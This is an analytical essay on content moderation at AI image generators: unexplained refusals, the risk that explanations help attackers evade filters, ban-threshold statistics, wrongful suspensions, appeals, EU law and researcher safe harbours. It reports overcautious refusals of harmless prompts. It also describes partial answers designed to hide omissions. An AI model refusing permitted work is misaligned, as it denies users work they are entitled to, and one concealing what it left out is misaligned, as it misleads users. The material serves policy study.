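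Users can't reliably predict refusals from the published rules. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) sent 161 prompts about subjects such as bodies, health and religion to five image generators. Only OpenAI's rules listed health as a restricted subject, but Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 blocked more of the health prompts than OpenAI's DALL·E 3 did. Both models classed their own pictures of "a person with severe acne" as unsafe.

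Some of the responses were misleading as well as unexplained. DALL·E 3, which Riccio and colleagues used through Microsoft's Bing, sometimes returned fewer pictures than usual or a message requesting a more specific prompt. A user who followed that message would add detail when the real problem was the prompt's subject. The researchers also found Midjourney hard to study because repeated flags could get them banned, so strikes can stop even researchers from working out the rules.

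A service might still have reason not to explain its refusals. In one study, every model refused any prompt containing the word "nude", even one describing visitors looking at a sculpture in a museum. Identifying the blocked word would have let an art teacher fix the prompt at once, but it would have helped an attacker just as quickly.

*Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) examined user reviews of apps and found that the most common complaint about moderation, at 29%, was that the app unexpectedly blocked harmless prompts. Only 6% complained that moderation let too much through. The study covered generative AI apps in general, so it doesn't show how often image generators block harmless prompts.

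### Do explanations teach people the rules?

Most of the evidence comes from Reddit, where moderators remove posts that break a community's rules. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019) and found that explaining removals reduced the odds of future removals. Bots' explanations worked about as well as people's. This is encouraging for image services, which could not employ enough staff to explain each refusal.

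Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed (*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, 2019). Of these users, 37% did not understand why, and those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. A later study of about 10,000 users, described in Alsup's *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (2026), linked removals to fewer later violations, with a stronger effect when moderators gave reasons.

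These studies observed Reddit users but did not randomly assign who got an explanation. Communities that explain their removals may also have clearer rules or more patient moderators, which could affect the results. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, tried to reduce this problem by matching people who had seen someone else's explanation with similar people who hadn't. Those who had seen an explanation later posted more than the others, but their posts were not significantly better.

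A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, tested a Reddit feature that shows people the relevant rule while they are writing and can block a post until they fix it. Among 97,616 people in 33 communities, those with the feature had 34.9% fewer posts removed automatically. They submitted 13% fewer posts, yet 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours.

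On an image generator, the same feature would help attackers, because a warning that appears as they type would let them test a prompt before submitting it, paying for an image or risking a flag. Reddit can tolerate this because many of its communities' rules concern format, such as ending a title with a question mark, and a person who learns to satisfy that kind of rule has done what the moderators wanted.

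For rules about harmful content, fewer removals could mean that people have learned to behave or that they have learned to avoid detection. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, raise this problem in a study of 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit. Their own measure doesn't resolve it. They estimate the probability that a user complied as

$$P(\text{compliance}) = (1 - P(\text{self-censorship})) \times (1 - P(\text{resistance}))$$

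where self-censorship means a sharp fall in posting and resistance means an unusually high rate of later removals. A user who kept posting forbidden material in a form that moderators missed would score as compliant. Zhou and colleagues also found that elaborate explanations, which reduced resistance to routine removals, could backfire after serious violations.

An image generator's logs would have the same weakness. If refusals fell after a company started giving reasons for them, the company would still have to inspect the images to find out whether users were asking for permitted images or getting forbidden ones in fewer attempts.

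### How people react to different refusals

Studies of chatbots measure how users feel about refusals, and such findings are easier to apply to image generators than findings about what users learn from them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Wester and colleagues in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of response using 3,840 ratings from 480 people. Participants liked flat refusals least. Explained refusals did somewhat better, especially on transparency, and so did refusals that offered related information. The best alternative to a full answer was partial compliance, a general answer without usable details, which had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal.

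For an image generator, the closest equivalent to a partial answer is a toned-down picture. A general answer about a sensitive subject can still be useful, but a toned-down picture may lack the one thing the user needed. Zheng and colleagues also designed their partial answers to look cooperative without admitting that anything was missing. An image generator that did the same would replace what the user requested without telling them.

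Explanations seem to help less when refusals are frequent. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, with answers from an AI system. Some participants saw no refusals, some saw two and some saw four. They rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5:

| Refusals among 18 responses | Without explanation | With explanation |
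|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The increase for people who saw four refusals was not statistically significant. If image users react the same way, explanations will be least effective for the users who most need them, such as artists whose work is often close to the limit of what is allowed.

This experiment may understate how much explanations help users of image generators. Its system refused because it had too little information or conflicting information, and participants could do nothing about either. Someone who learns that an image generator objected to violence can at least remove the blood. Even so, the explanation in the experiment made occasional refusals more acceptable, though it was only a few words long and told people almost nothing. A service might get some of the same benefit from a short reason that is nearly useless to an attacker.

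However, satisfaction alone is a poor guide. Participants preferred wrong answers to refusals even though they rated the wrong answers less accurate than the correct ones. A company that judged its refusals only by customer ratings might conclude that it should give wrong answers instead of refusing.

### What developers lose

An error with no category or stage leaves a developer unsure whether to retry. If the service has a fault, the app should try again. If a filter refused the prompt, retrying will usually waste time and add another flag. If the output checker rejected the picture, a retry may well succeed because the model will generate a different one.

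Apps often retry failed requests automatically. If an app makes three more attempts after any error it doesn't recognise, one refused prompt becomes four flagged queries. A user who pressed the button only twice would have eight, which could put them over a seven-strike limit, and neither the user nor the developer would know why.

Vague errors also prevent developers from helping their customers. The developer of a photo-editing app can't tell a customer whether to change the wording or upload a different picture without knowing which one the filter rejected. The developer also can't see whether most complaints come from a single category and report that pattern to the image company.

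### When must a company give reasons?

European law requires reasons for some moderation decisions, but probably not for most refused pictures. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide and ask them to store, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, these services must give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict user-provided content for being illegal or breaking their terms. The duty applies when they remove an item, block access to it or make it less visible, and when they suspend or close an account.

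A refused generation doesn't fit this description well. The service hasn't removed or hidden the user's prompt, and the service's own model makes the picture. If a prompt filter stopped the request, no picture ever existed. Article 17 is more likely to apply when a company removes a user's picture from a public gallery, and most likely when it bans an account for breaking the rules.

The image generator must also count as a hosting service. A generator that saves its users' prompts, uploads and pictures fits the definition better than an API that returns a picture and keeps nothing. Small companies are exempt from the Act's rules on suspending repeat offenders, but not from this requirement.

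Where Article 17 applies, the company must state the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which law or term the user broke and why, and how the user can challenge the decision. The statement must be as precise as reasonably possible and give the user a real chance to contest the decision. "You violated our policies" is therefore almost certainly too vague. Naming the rule and the prompts that broke it would probably be specific enough. The article doesn't expressly require a company to reveal a filter's score or the exact words that triggered it.

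Companies and users already disagree about how much detail this requires. The German civil rights organisation GFF has filed a complaint against TikTok, arguing that the reasons it gives for removing posts and suspending accounts are often too vague for users to contest the decisions. Individuals may also find the duty hard to enforce because, according to the law professor Steve Peers (2026), the courts have not yet clarified whether people can sue the largest platforms for breaking the Act or must leave enforcement to the European Commission.

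Data-protection law gives people a separate right to an explanation, but only for important decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions that software makes on its own and that have legal or similarly significant effects. For these decisions, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Refusing a single image would almost never qualify, but closing an account that someone needs for work might, if no human took a meaningful part in the decision.

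In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much a company must explain, after an automated credit check stopped a woman from getting a phone contract. The court decided that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, and suggested that a company might instead show how different personal data would have changed the result. That works for credit because people can't easily change their income or payment history. But anyone can change a prompt, so telling users which changes would have got it accepted would also help attackers. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court has to weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

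### How much of the reason to give

A service can give part of the reason for a refusal, or give the full reason to fewer people. None of the experiments on explanations measured what an attacker would learn from them, and none of the attacks on image generators tested partial and full explanations separately.

| What the service offers | What an attacker could learn | What researchers have measured |
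|---|---|---|
| The broad rule, without the trigger | Up to 2 bits per refusal with four equally likely rules | Users' reactions to brief explanations in text |
| A permitted alternative | A request that should pass, and a hint about the trigger | Users' reactions to redirection in text |
| Fuller reasons for verified users | The full reason, if the attacker has a verified account | Neither benefit nor cost |
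| Fuller reasons on appeal | The full reason, but slowly | Neither benefit nor cost |

Naming the broad rule is the easiest of these to defend, because attackers can usually guess it. Honest users often can't, because they didn't expect the filter to block their prompt. But a category can be too broad to help anyone. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a forum thread about the 2019 Reddit study, one user complained that a flag for "inappropriate" content needed more structure, because people would reply that their post was fine.

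*Moderator* (2024) comes closest to testing secrecy against human attackers. The study asked people to get forbidden pictures from a restricted version of the SDXL image model without telling them the policy, and paid a $1 bonus for success. Everyone had quickly succeeded with the ordinary model, but 65% couldn't do it within 15 attempts with the restricted one. Because the study compared two models, it doesn't show whether knowing the policy would have helped.

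Suggesting an alternative saves the honest user the most work. Someone whose battlefield scene is too bloody could accept a version without visible wounds, knowing what had changed. But an attacker could compare the suggestion with the original prompt and see what triggered the filter. A fixed suggestion for each category would reveal little more than the category, but it would often be unrelated to what the user wanted to draw.

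Explaining refusals only to verified users makes it harder for attackers to search for prompts that get past the filter, but an attacker who gets verified sees the same details, and any verified user can share them. A hobbyist without an accepted identity document would still have to guess why a prompt was refused.

Appeals are too slow to guide an attacker's search program, but few honest users will wait a day to learn why the generator refused a harmless prompt. Appeals therefore suit account penalties better than single refusals.

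A service could instead explain the first few refusals each month immediately and leave the rest unexplained. Suppose it explains three a month, and each refusal is equally likely to come from any of four rules. An attacker refused 20 times in a month would then get at most 6 bits of extra information, instead of the 40 bits from explaining every refusal. A person with an occasional false positive would never notice the limit. The artists in the study by Taylor and colleagues would reach it within days, and would have to guess the reason for about nine refusals in ten.

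## How often do strikes and bans hit innocent users?

Anyone who uses an image generator heavily enough will eventually collect a strike by mistake. Someone who makes 300 permitted images a month, on a service that wrongly flags 1% of them, can expect three flags a month. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of at least $k$ flags in a month that averages $\lambda$ is approximately

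$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\lambda^i}{i!}$$

For users who average three flags a month, the chance of getting three or more in a given month is about 58%, and the chance of seven or more is about 3.4%. A service that closed accounts at the seventh flag and reset the count every month would ban about a third of these users within a year.

Cutting the filter's error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, makes a wrongful ban about a million times less likely. The same user would then get an average of 0.3 flags a month, and the chance of getting seven would be about one in 30 million.

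It isn't clear which of those error rates is more realistic. At the 5.9% rate in OpenAI's GPT-4o test, 300 images would lead to about 18 flags, but that test used unusually difficult requests.

### Mistakes that keep hitting the same people

Mistaken refusals cluster around particular words and subjects, and people tend to return to subjects they like, so the same user can be wrongly refused repeatedly. One user in *Worried about being banned* found that DALL·E 3 refused a prompt for a hand holding an egg but accepted a longer description of the same thing. Another had trouble with scenes in the style of Japanese romance games. In *Dall-E 2 false positives for content violations*, a user asked for a cartoon of a tourist among fashionably dressed women in a Japanese town. DALL·E 2 refused and warned that further violations could lead to automatic suspension. The user removed the two words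 that seemed most likely to have caused the refusal and got the same warning.

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the pictures made by 90% of users and 9.1% of the pictures made by the other 10%, perhaps because they draw nudes or battlefields. The average error rate is still 1%, but the users with difficult subjects now expect about 27 flags a month, and practically all of them reach the seven that trigger a ban. The service would ban 10% of its innocent users in the first month, instead of the 3.4% it would ban if the error rate were the same for everyone. Nearly all of the banned users would work on the same few subjects.

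A company that looked only at its average error rate would miss this and might also misjudge a stricter rule. If the service banned people at the third flag, 58% of users would get banned in a month if mistakes were evenly spread, but only about 10% if mistakes were concentrated, because most people would almost never be flagged.

### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold makes an attacker buy more accounts, but it can also get more innocent users banned. The table below compares users who each make 300 permitted images a month with an attacker who collects 20 flags before finding a prompt that works.

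| Account closes at | Innocent users banned in a month, mistakes spread evenly | Innocent users banned in a month, mistakes concentrated | Accounts the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st flag | 95% | 33% | 21 |
| 3rd flag | 58% | 10% | 7 |
| 5th flag | 18% | 10% | 5 |
| 7th flag | 3.4% | 10% | 3 |
| 10th flag | 0.1% | 10% | 3 |

Lowering the ban threshold from seven flags to three means the attacker needs four more accounts, which cost 40 cents in total at ten cents each, or $120 at $30 each. If mistaken flags are spread evenly across users, the same change bans about 17 times as many innocent people.

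None of these thresholds protects people who draw difficult subjects. A limit of 40 flags a month would spare nearly all of them but would never stop the attacker, who needs only 20. Counting flags can't separate the two groups, because these innocent users get more flags than the attacker does.

Services ban far fewer ordinary users when strikes expire. At an error rate of 0.1%, a seven-strike limit bans almost none of these users if the count resets monthly. If strikes never expire, the same limit bans about 7% of them in the first year and 58% within two years. Expiry barely weakens the limit against a program that finishes its search in minutes, but a patient attacker can spread the flags over several months.

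A service can also count minor violations as half a strike each, so that a user needs 14 minor flags to lose an account. If mistakes are evenly spread and occur at the 1% rate, this lowers the monthly chance of a wrongful ban from 3.4% to about one in 300,000. But it also means the attacker in the table needs two accounts instead of three.

But the filter usually decides how serious a violation is, and it can get that wrong too. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)* (jungwuk), a developer reported losing a ChatGPT account under OpenAI's most serious label. The developer first blamed instructions telling a moderation bot to delete sexual content involving children, then later blamed a stranger's chat message that a translation tool had sent through the account. OpenAI rejected the appeal, and only the developer's side is public. If either explanation is right, weighting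 penalties by severity would have made the mistake worse.

The remaining option is human review before a ban. As OpenAI points out, automated systems may not fully capture intent or nuance. The workload can be modest. If a million people each made 300 images a month and the filter's mistakes were evenly spread at 1%, about 33,500 innocent accounts would reach seven flags each month. At five minutes per account, reviewing them would take about 2,800 hours, or the work of 17 full-time reviewers. If the mistakes were concentrated among some users, the workload would roughly triple.

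### Suspensions at image services

Most evidence about wrongful suspensions at image generators comes from users, and the companies rarely confirm or deny the details. In July 2023, people using Microsoft's Bing Image Creator complained that it refused almost everything, including a picture of an apple. Some reported that it then locked them out for an hour, according to PiunikaWeb's *Bing Image Creator against content policy error annoys users* (2023).

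The problem returned that October, when the service issued violation warnings for prompts such as a cat in a cowboy hat and boots. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts* reported that Bing acknowledged it could block safe content by mistake. Bing also blocked pictures that people requested through its own random-image option, which was the clearest sign of a faulty filter. According to TweakTown's *Strict censorship of pics is reportedly making Bing Image Creator unusable*, Microsoft was already working to relax the filter.

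A more recent complaint also involves a request that the service had suggested. In *My Copilot service has been suspended in error*, Navdeep Singh (2026), a practising Sikh, described asking Microsoft's Copilot for ideas for pictures of the Sikh Gurus, then asking it to make one of the pictures it suggested. Microsoft sent emails about conduct violations and suspended Singh's service. A forum moderator had no access to the account and could only refer Singh to customer support.

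OpenAI deactivated a user's account after the user tried variations of one picture, according to the forum thread *Account banned, but why?*. The user had asked for a man in a tuxedo and a golden motorcycle helmet riding a BMX bike on a Las Vegas stage, then changed the venue, the clothes and the bike after several refusals. The user had bought more credits less than an hour before the ban.

These reports show that image services probably suspend innocent people, but they don't show how often. People who deserved a ban may also complain, and many who were wrongly locked out for an hour will have waited without reporting it.

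### Larger failures elsewhere

Other online services have confirmed far more wrongful bans. These cases don't involve image generation, but they show how automated penalties fail.

In July 2026 the chat service Discord admitted banning about 8,200 accounts by mistake since May, and another 200 over one weekend. Its system, which compares uploads with known harmful material, had flagged harmless pictures of grids, such as chessboards and inventory screens from the game Minecraft. One user reported being permanently suspended for child sexual abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*).

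Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the error affected only about one in 24,000 of them. That average doesn't measure the risk to users who posted chess positions.

Discord's system was meant to pause a user's uploads until a staff member had reviewed the match. Instead, a bug banned the accounts and then stopped the bans from lifting automatically, according to Discord statements quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026). Discord said it had restored every affected account, but users disputed this in a note added to its post on X. An image service that also relies on automated matching followed by human review has to check that its software waits for the reviewer.

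Meta uses AI both to judge accounts and to handle appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband on Facebook and Instagram and had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

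Meta responded that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said its older tools had banned the five accounts *The New York Times* had asked about. Even if the new tools are better, a 13% reduction doesn't show how many mistakes remain. If Meta used the new tools to judge 20% more accounts than its staff had, they would make about 4% more mistakes in total.

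An issue at OpenAI also caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended", according to the company's status page. The incident began on June 5, 2026, and OpenAI took almost 17 hours to close it, according to Pingoru's copy of the updates, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). It affected the login system and the coding tool Codex, and nothing in the updates connects the suspensions with images.

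### Losing a feature or losing an account

The harm from a wrongful ban depends on what the company takes away. If a heavy user has a 3.4% chance each month of losing an image tool for a day, the average loss is about 49 minutes of access a month, an annoyance most people could tolerate. The average is a poor measure of harm when a ban also removes an account holding years of email, because the users affected lose so much.

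In November 2026, a developer known as Noah posted that Google had banned his account while he was completing an identity check for Antigravity, its AI coding app. Millions of people saw the post, and other developers began saying they would keep Google's Gemini models away from their main accounts. Google restored the account within a day. It called the suspension a mistake by systems that look for hijacked accounts and said it had nothing to do with AI use (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*).

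Google also said that when people misuse Gemini or Antigravity, its standard approach is to warn them and then disable only that service. Its written policy is less reassuring, because repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the whole Google account. A "standard approach" also leaves room for exceptions, and Google did not say how many violations it allows after a warning.

Keeping penalties separate is harder when services depend on one another. Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained that Google froze his payments account because of a payment for fried chicken. The freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. Sharma notes that Andersen did not report losing his whole Google account. An image company that bans a customer's payment details could cause a similar chain of problems.

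An AI account can also hold work that is hard to replace. In the thread *Account Deactivated*, a subscriber described losing more than 30 customised versions of ChatGPT and over 15 AI agents in July 2026, all used for daily business. If a company believes someone is misusing its image generator, it can turn off image generation for that user and leave their other work available. It could also let banned users download their files.

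In June 2026, the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions, upheld a permanent ban on someone who had threatened a journalist, but raised concerns about how Meta disables accounts (*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, 2026). The Board wanted penalties to match the violation. For a forbidden post, it suggested a period in which the user could read but not post, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

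Removing only the image tool deters attackers less than banning the whole account, but an attacker may have opened the account only to make pictures and would then lose little more from a full ban. The extra harm from a full ban therefore falls mainly on people who use the account for something else, which is a strong argument for removing only the image tool in all but the most serious cases.

### How often appeals succeed

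The best figures come from the European Union, where online platforms must let users challenge moderation decisions. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they reported an outcome, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. Over two years, platforms of all sizes reversed about 30% of 165 million contested decisions, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

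Those totals include removed posts and shop listings as well as suspended accounts, and none of them is for an image generator. OpenAI files an EU report covering ChatGPT and its Sora 1 video generator. But the company counts warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so the suspension totals will overstate how many people lost access.

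The share of appealed bans that are reversed can overstate the share of all bans that were wrong, because innocent users are more likely to appeal. Suppose a service bans 1,000 accounts and 100 of the bans are wrong. If half of the innocent users appeal but only a tenth of the guilty ones do, the service receives 140 appeals. A perfect reviewer would reverse 50 of those bans, or 36%, although only 10% of all the bans were wrong.

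A low rate of successful appeals can be just as misleading. According to NEWS.am, Discord reported in an older quarterly report that it had received 122,714 appeals and restored 733 accounts, or 0.6%. That might mean that Discord's bans were almost always right, or that its reviewers rarely changed their minds even when a ban was wrong.

Independent reviewers side with users far more often. Maynard found that outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 EU disputes they decided in the second half of 2025, though only people with strong cases may have gone that far. The evidence can also be incomplete. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content that led to the decision. Without that content, nobody outside the company can tell whether the ban was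 justified. An image service would therefore need to keep flagged prompts and pictures until the appeal deadline had passed, even though storing them reduces users' privacy.

Appealing can make things worse. YouTube alone imposed about 1.5 million suspensions in those six months for complaints that it considered clearly unfounded. A user may also use up their only appeal by filing it too early. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) reported appealing an OpenAI ban immediately and losing, while people who waited got their accounts back when OpenAI fixed an error that affected many users. An OpenAI representative replied that this ban came a day before the error and that a specialist team had reviewed it manually. The representative confirmed that support staff could not reopen a final decision. Whoever is right, a company that discovers a fault in its filter should recheck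 the appeals it has rejected.

### Researchers who look like attackers

Safety researchers are a special case because their flags aren't mistakes. To test whether a filter works, they have to send it requests it should refuse. A study of 100 forbidden requests, with 40 queries for each and half of them flagged, would produce 2,000 flags. At seven flags per account, the researcher would need 286 accounts, which is impossible on a service that allows one verified account per person.

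Even a small test can end in a ban. Tim Boucher, an independent researcher, found that Midjourney's version 6 sometimes produced nude pictures when he asked only for photographs of a beach party. Midjourney banned him shortly after he publicized the flaw, according to The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney's Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform*. The timing suggests that the publicity led to the ban, but Thalen reports that Boucher had repeated the request many times, so an automatic count of forbidden pictures could also have triggered it.

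*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. A legal safe harbour would be a company's promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue doesn't stop an automatic system from closing an account.

The main objection to exempting researchers is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues accept that it is difficult to tell them apart, and suggest that a company may need to review exemptions in advance, or at least when someone reports an unfair suspension. Advance review makes a claim of good intentions easier to believe. Midjourney banned the video editor Justin Brown for making realistic pictures of politicians cheating on their wives, which he described as a warning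 about AI and blackmail. Harrison Dupré is somewhat suspicious of that explanation in *Guy Banned by Midjourney for Generating Images of Politicians Cheating*. If Brown had registered his plan first, Midjourney could have judged it before he made the pictures.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of early 2025, no major developer of general-purpose AI models offered comprehensive protection for outside testing, and that company policies often discouraged such testing.

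Legal protection for researchers has since improved a little. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It gives researchers clear authorisation and legal protection when they test a participating company's systems. CyberScoop explains that it builds partly on a US Department of Justice policy from about four years earlier, under which the department stopped seeking charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But companies choose whether to adopt HackerOne's terms, and authorisation helps an image researcher only if it is recorded in the system that counts strikes.

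Some companies also run access programmes for researchers they select, and the UK's AI Security Institute had accounts at Anthropic and OpenAI that were exempt from bans. Few people can get that kind of access. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre argued that only these programmes give explicit permission, so other researchers fear losing their accounts, which limits who does the work.

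An image service could exempt approved researchers from strikes without giving them extra feedback. Their results would then apply to the public service, and an attacker who obtained an exemption would still face the same filters and opaque refusals. But only the rate limit would restrict that attacker's search for prompts that pass the filters, so the service would also need to cap the number of queries and monitor the account.

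Advance approval would not have helped Boucher much, since he came across the problem while asking for an ordinary picture. People like him need a way to report what they found and get their flags removed afterward.
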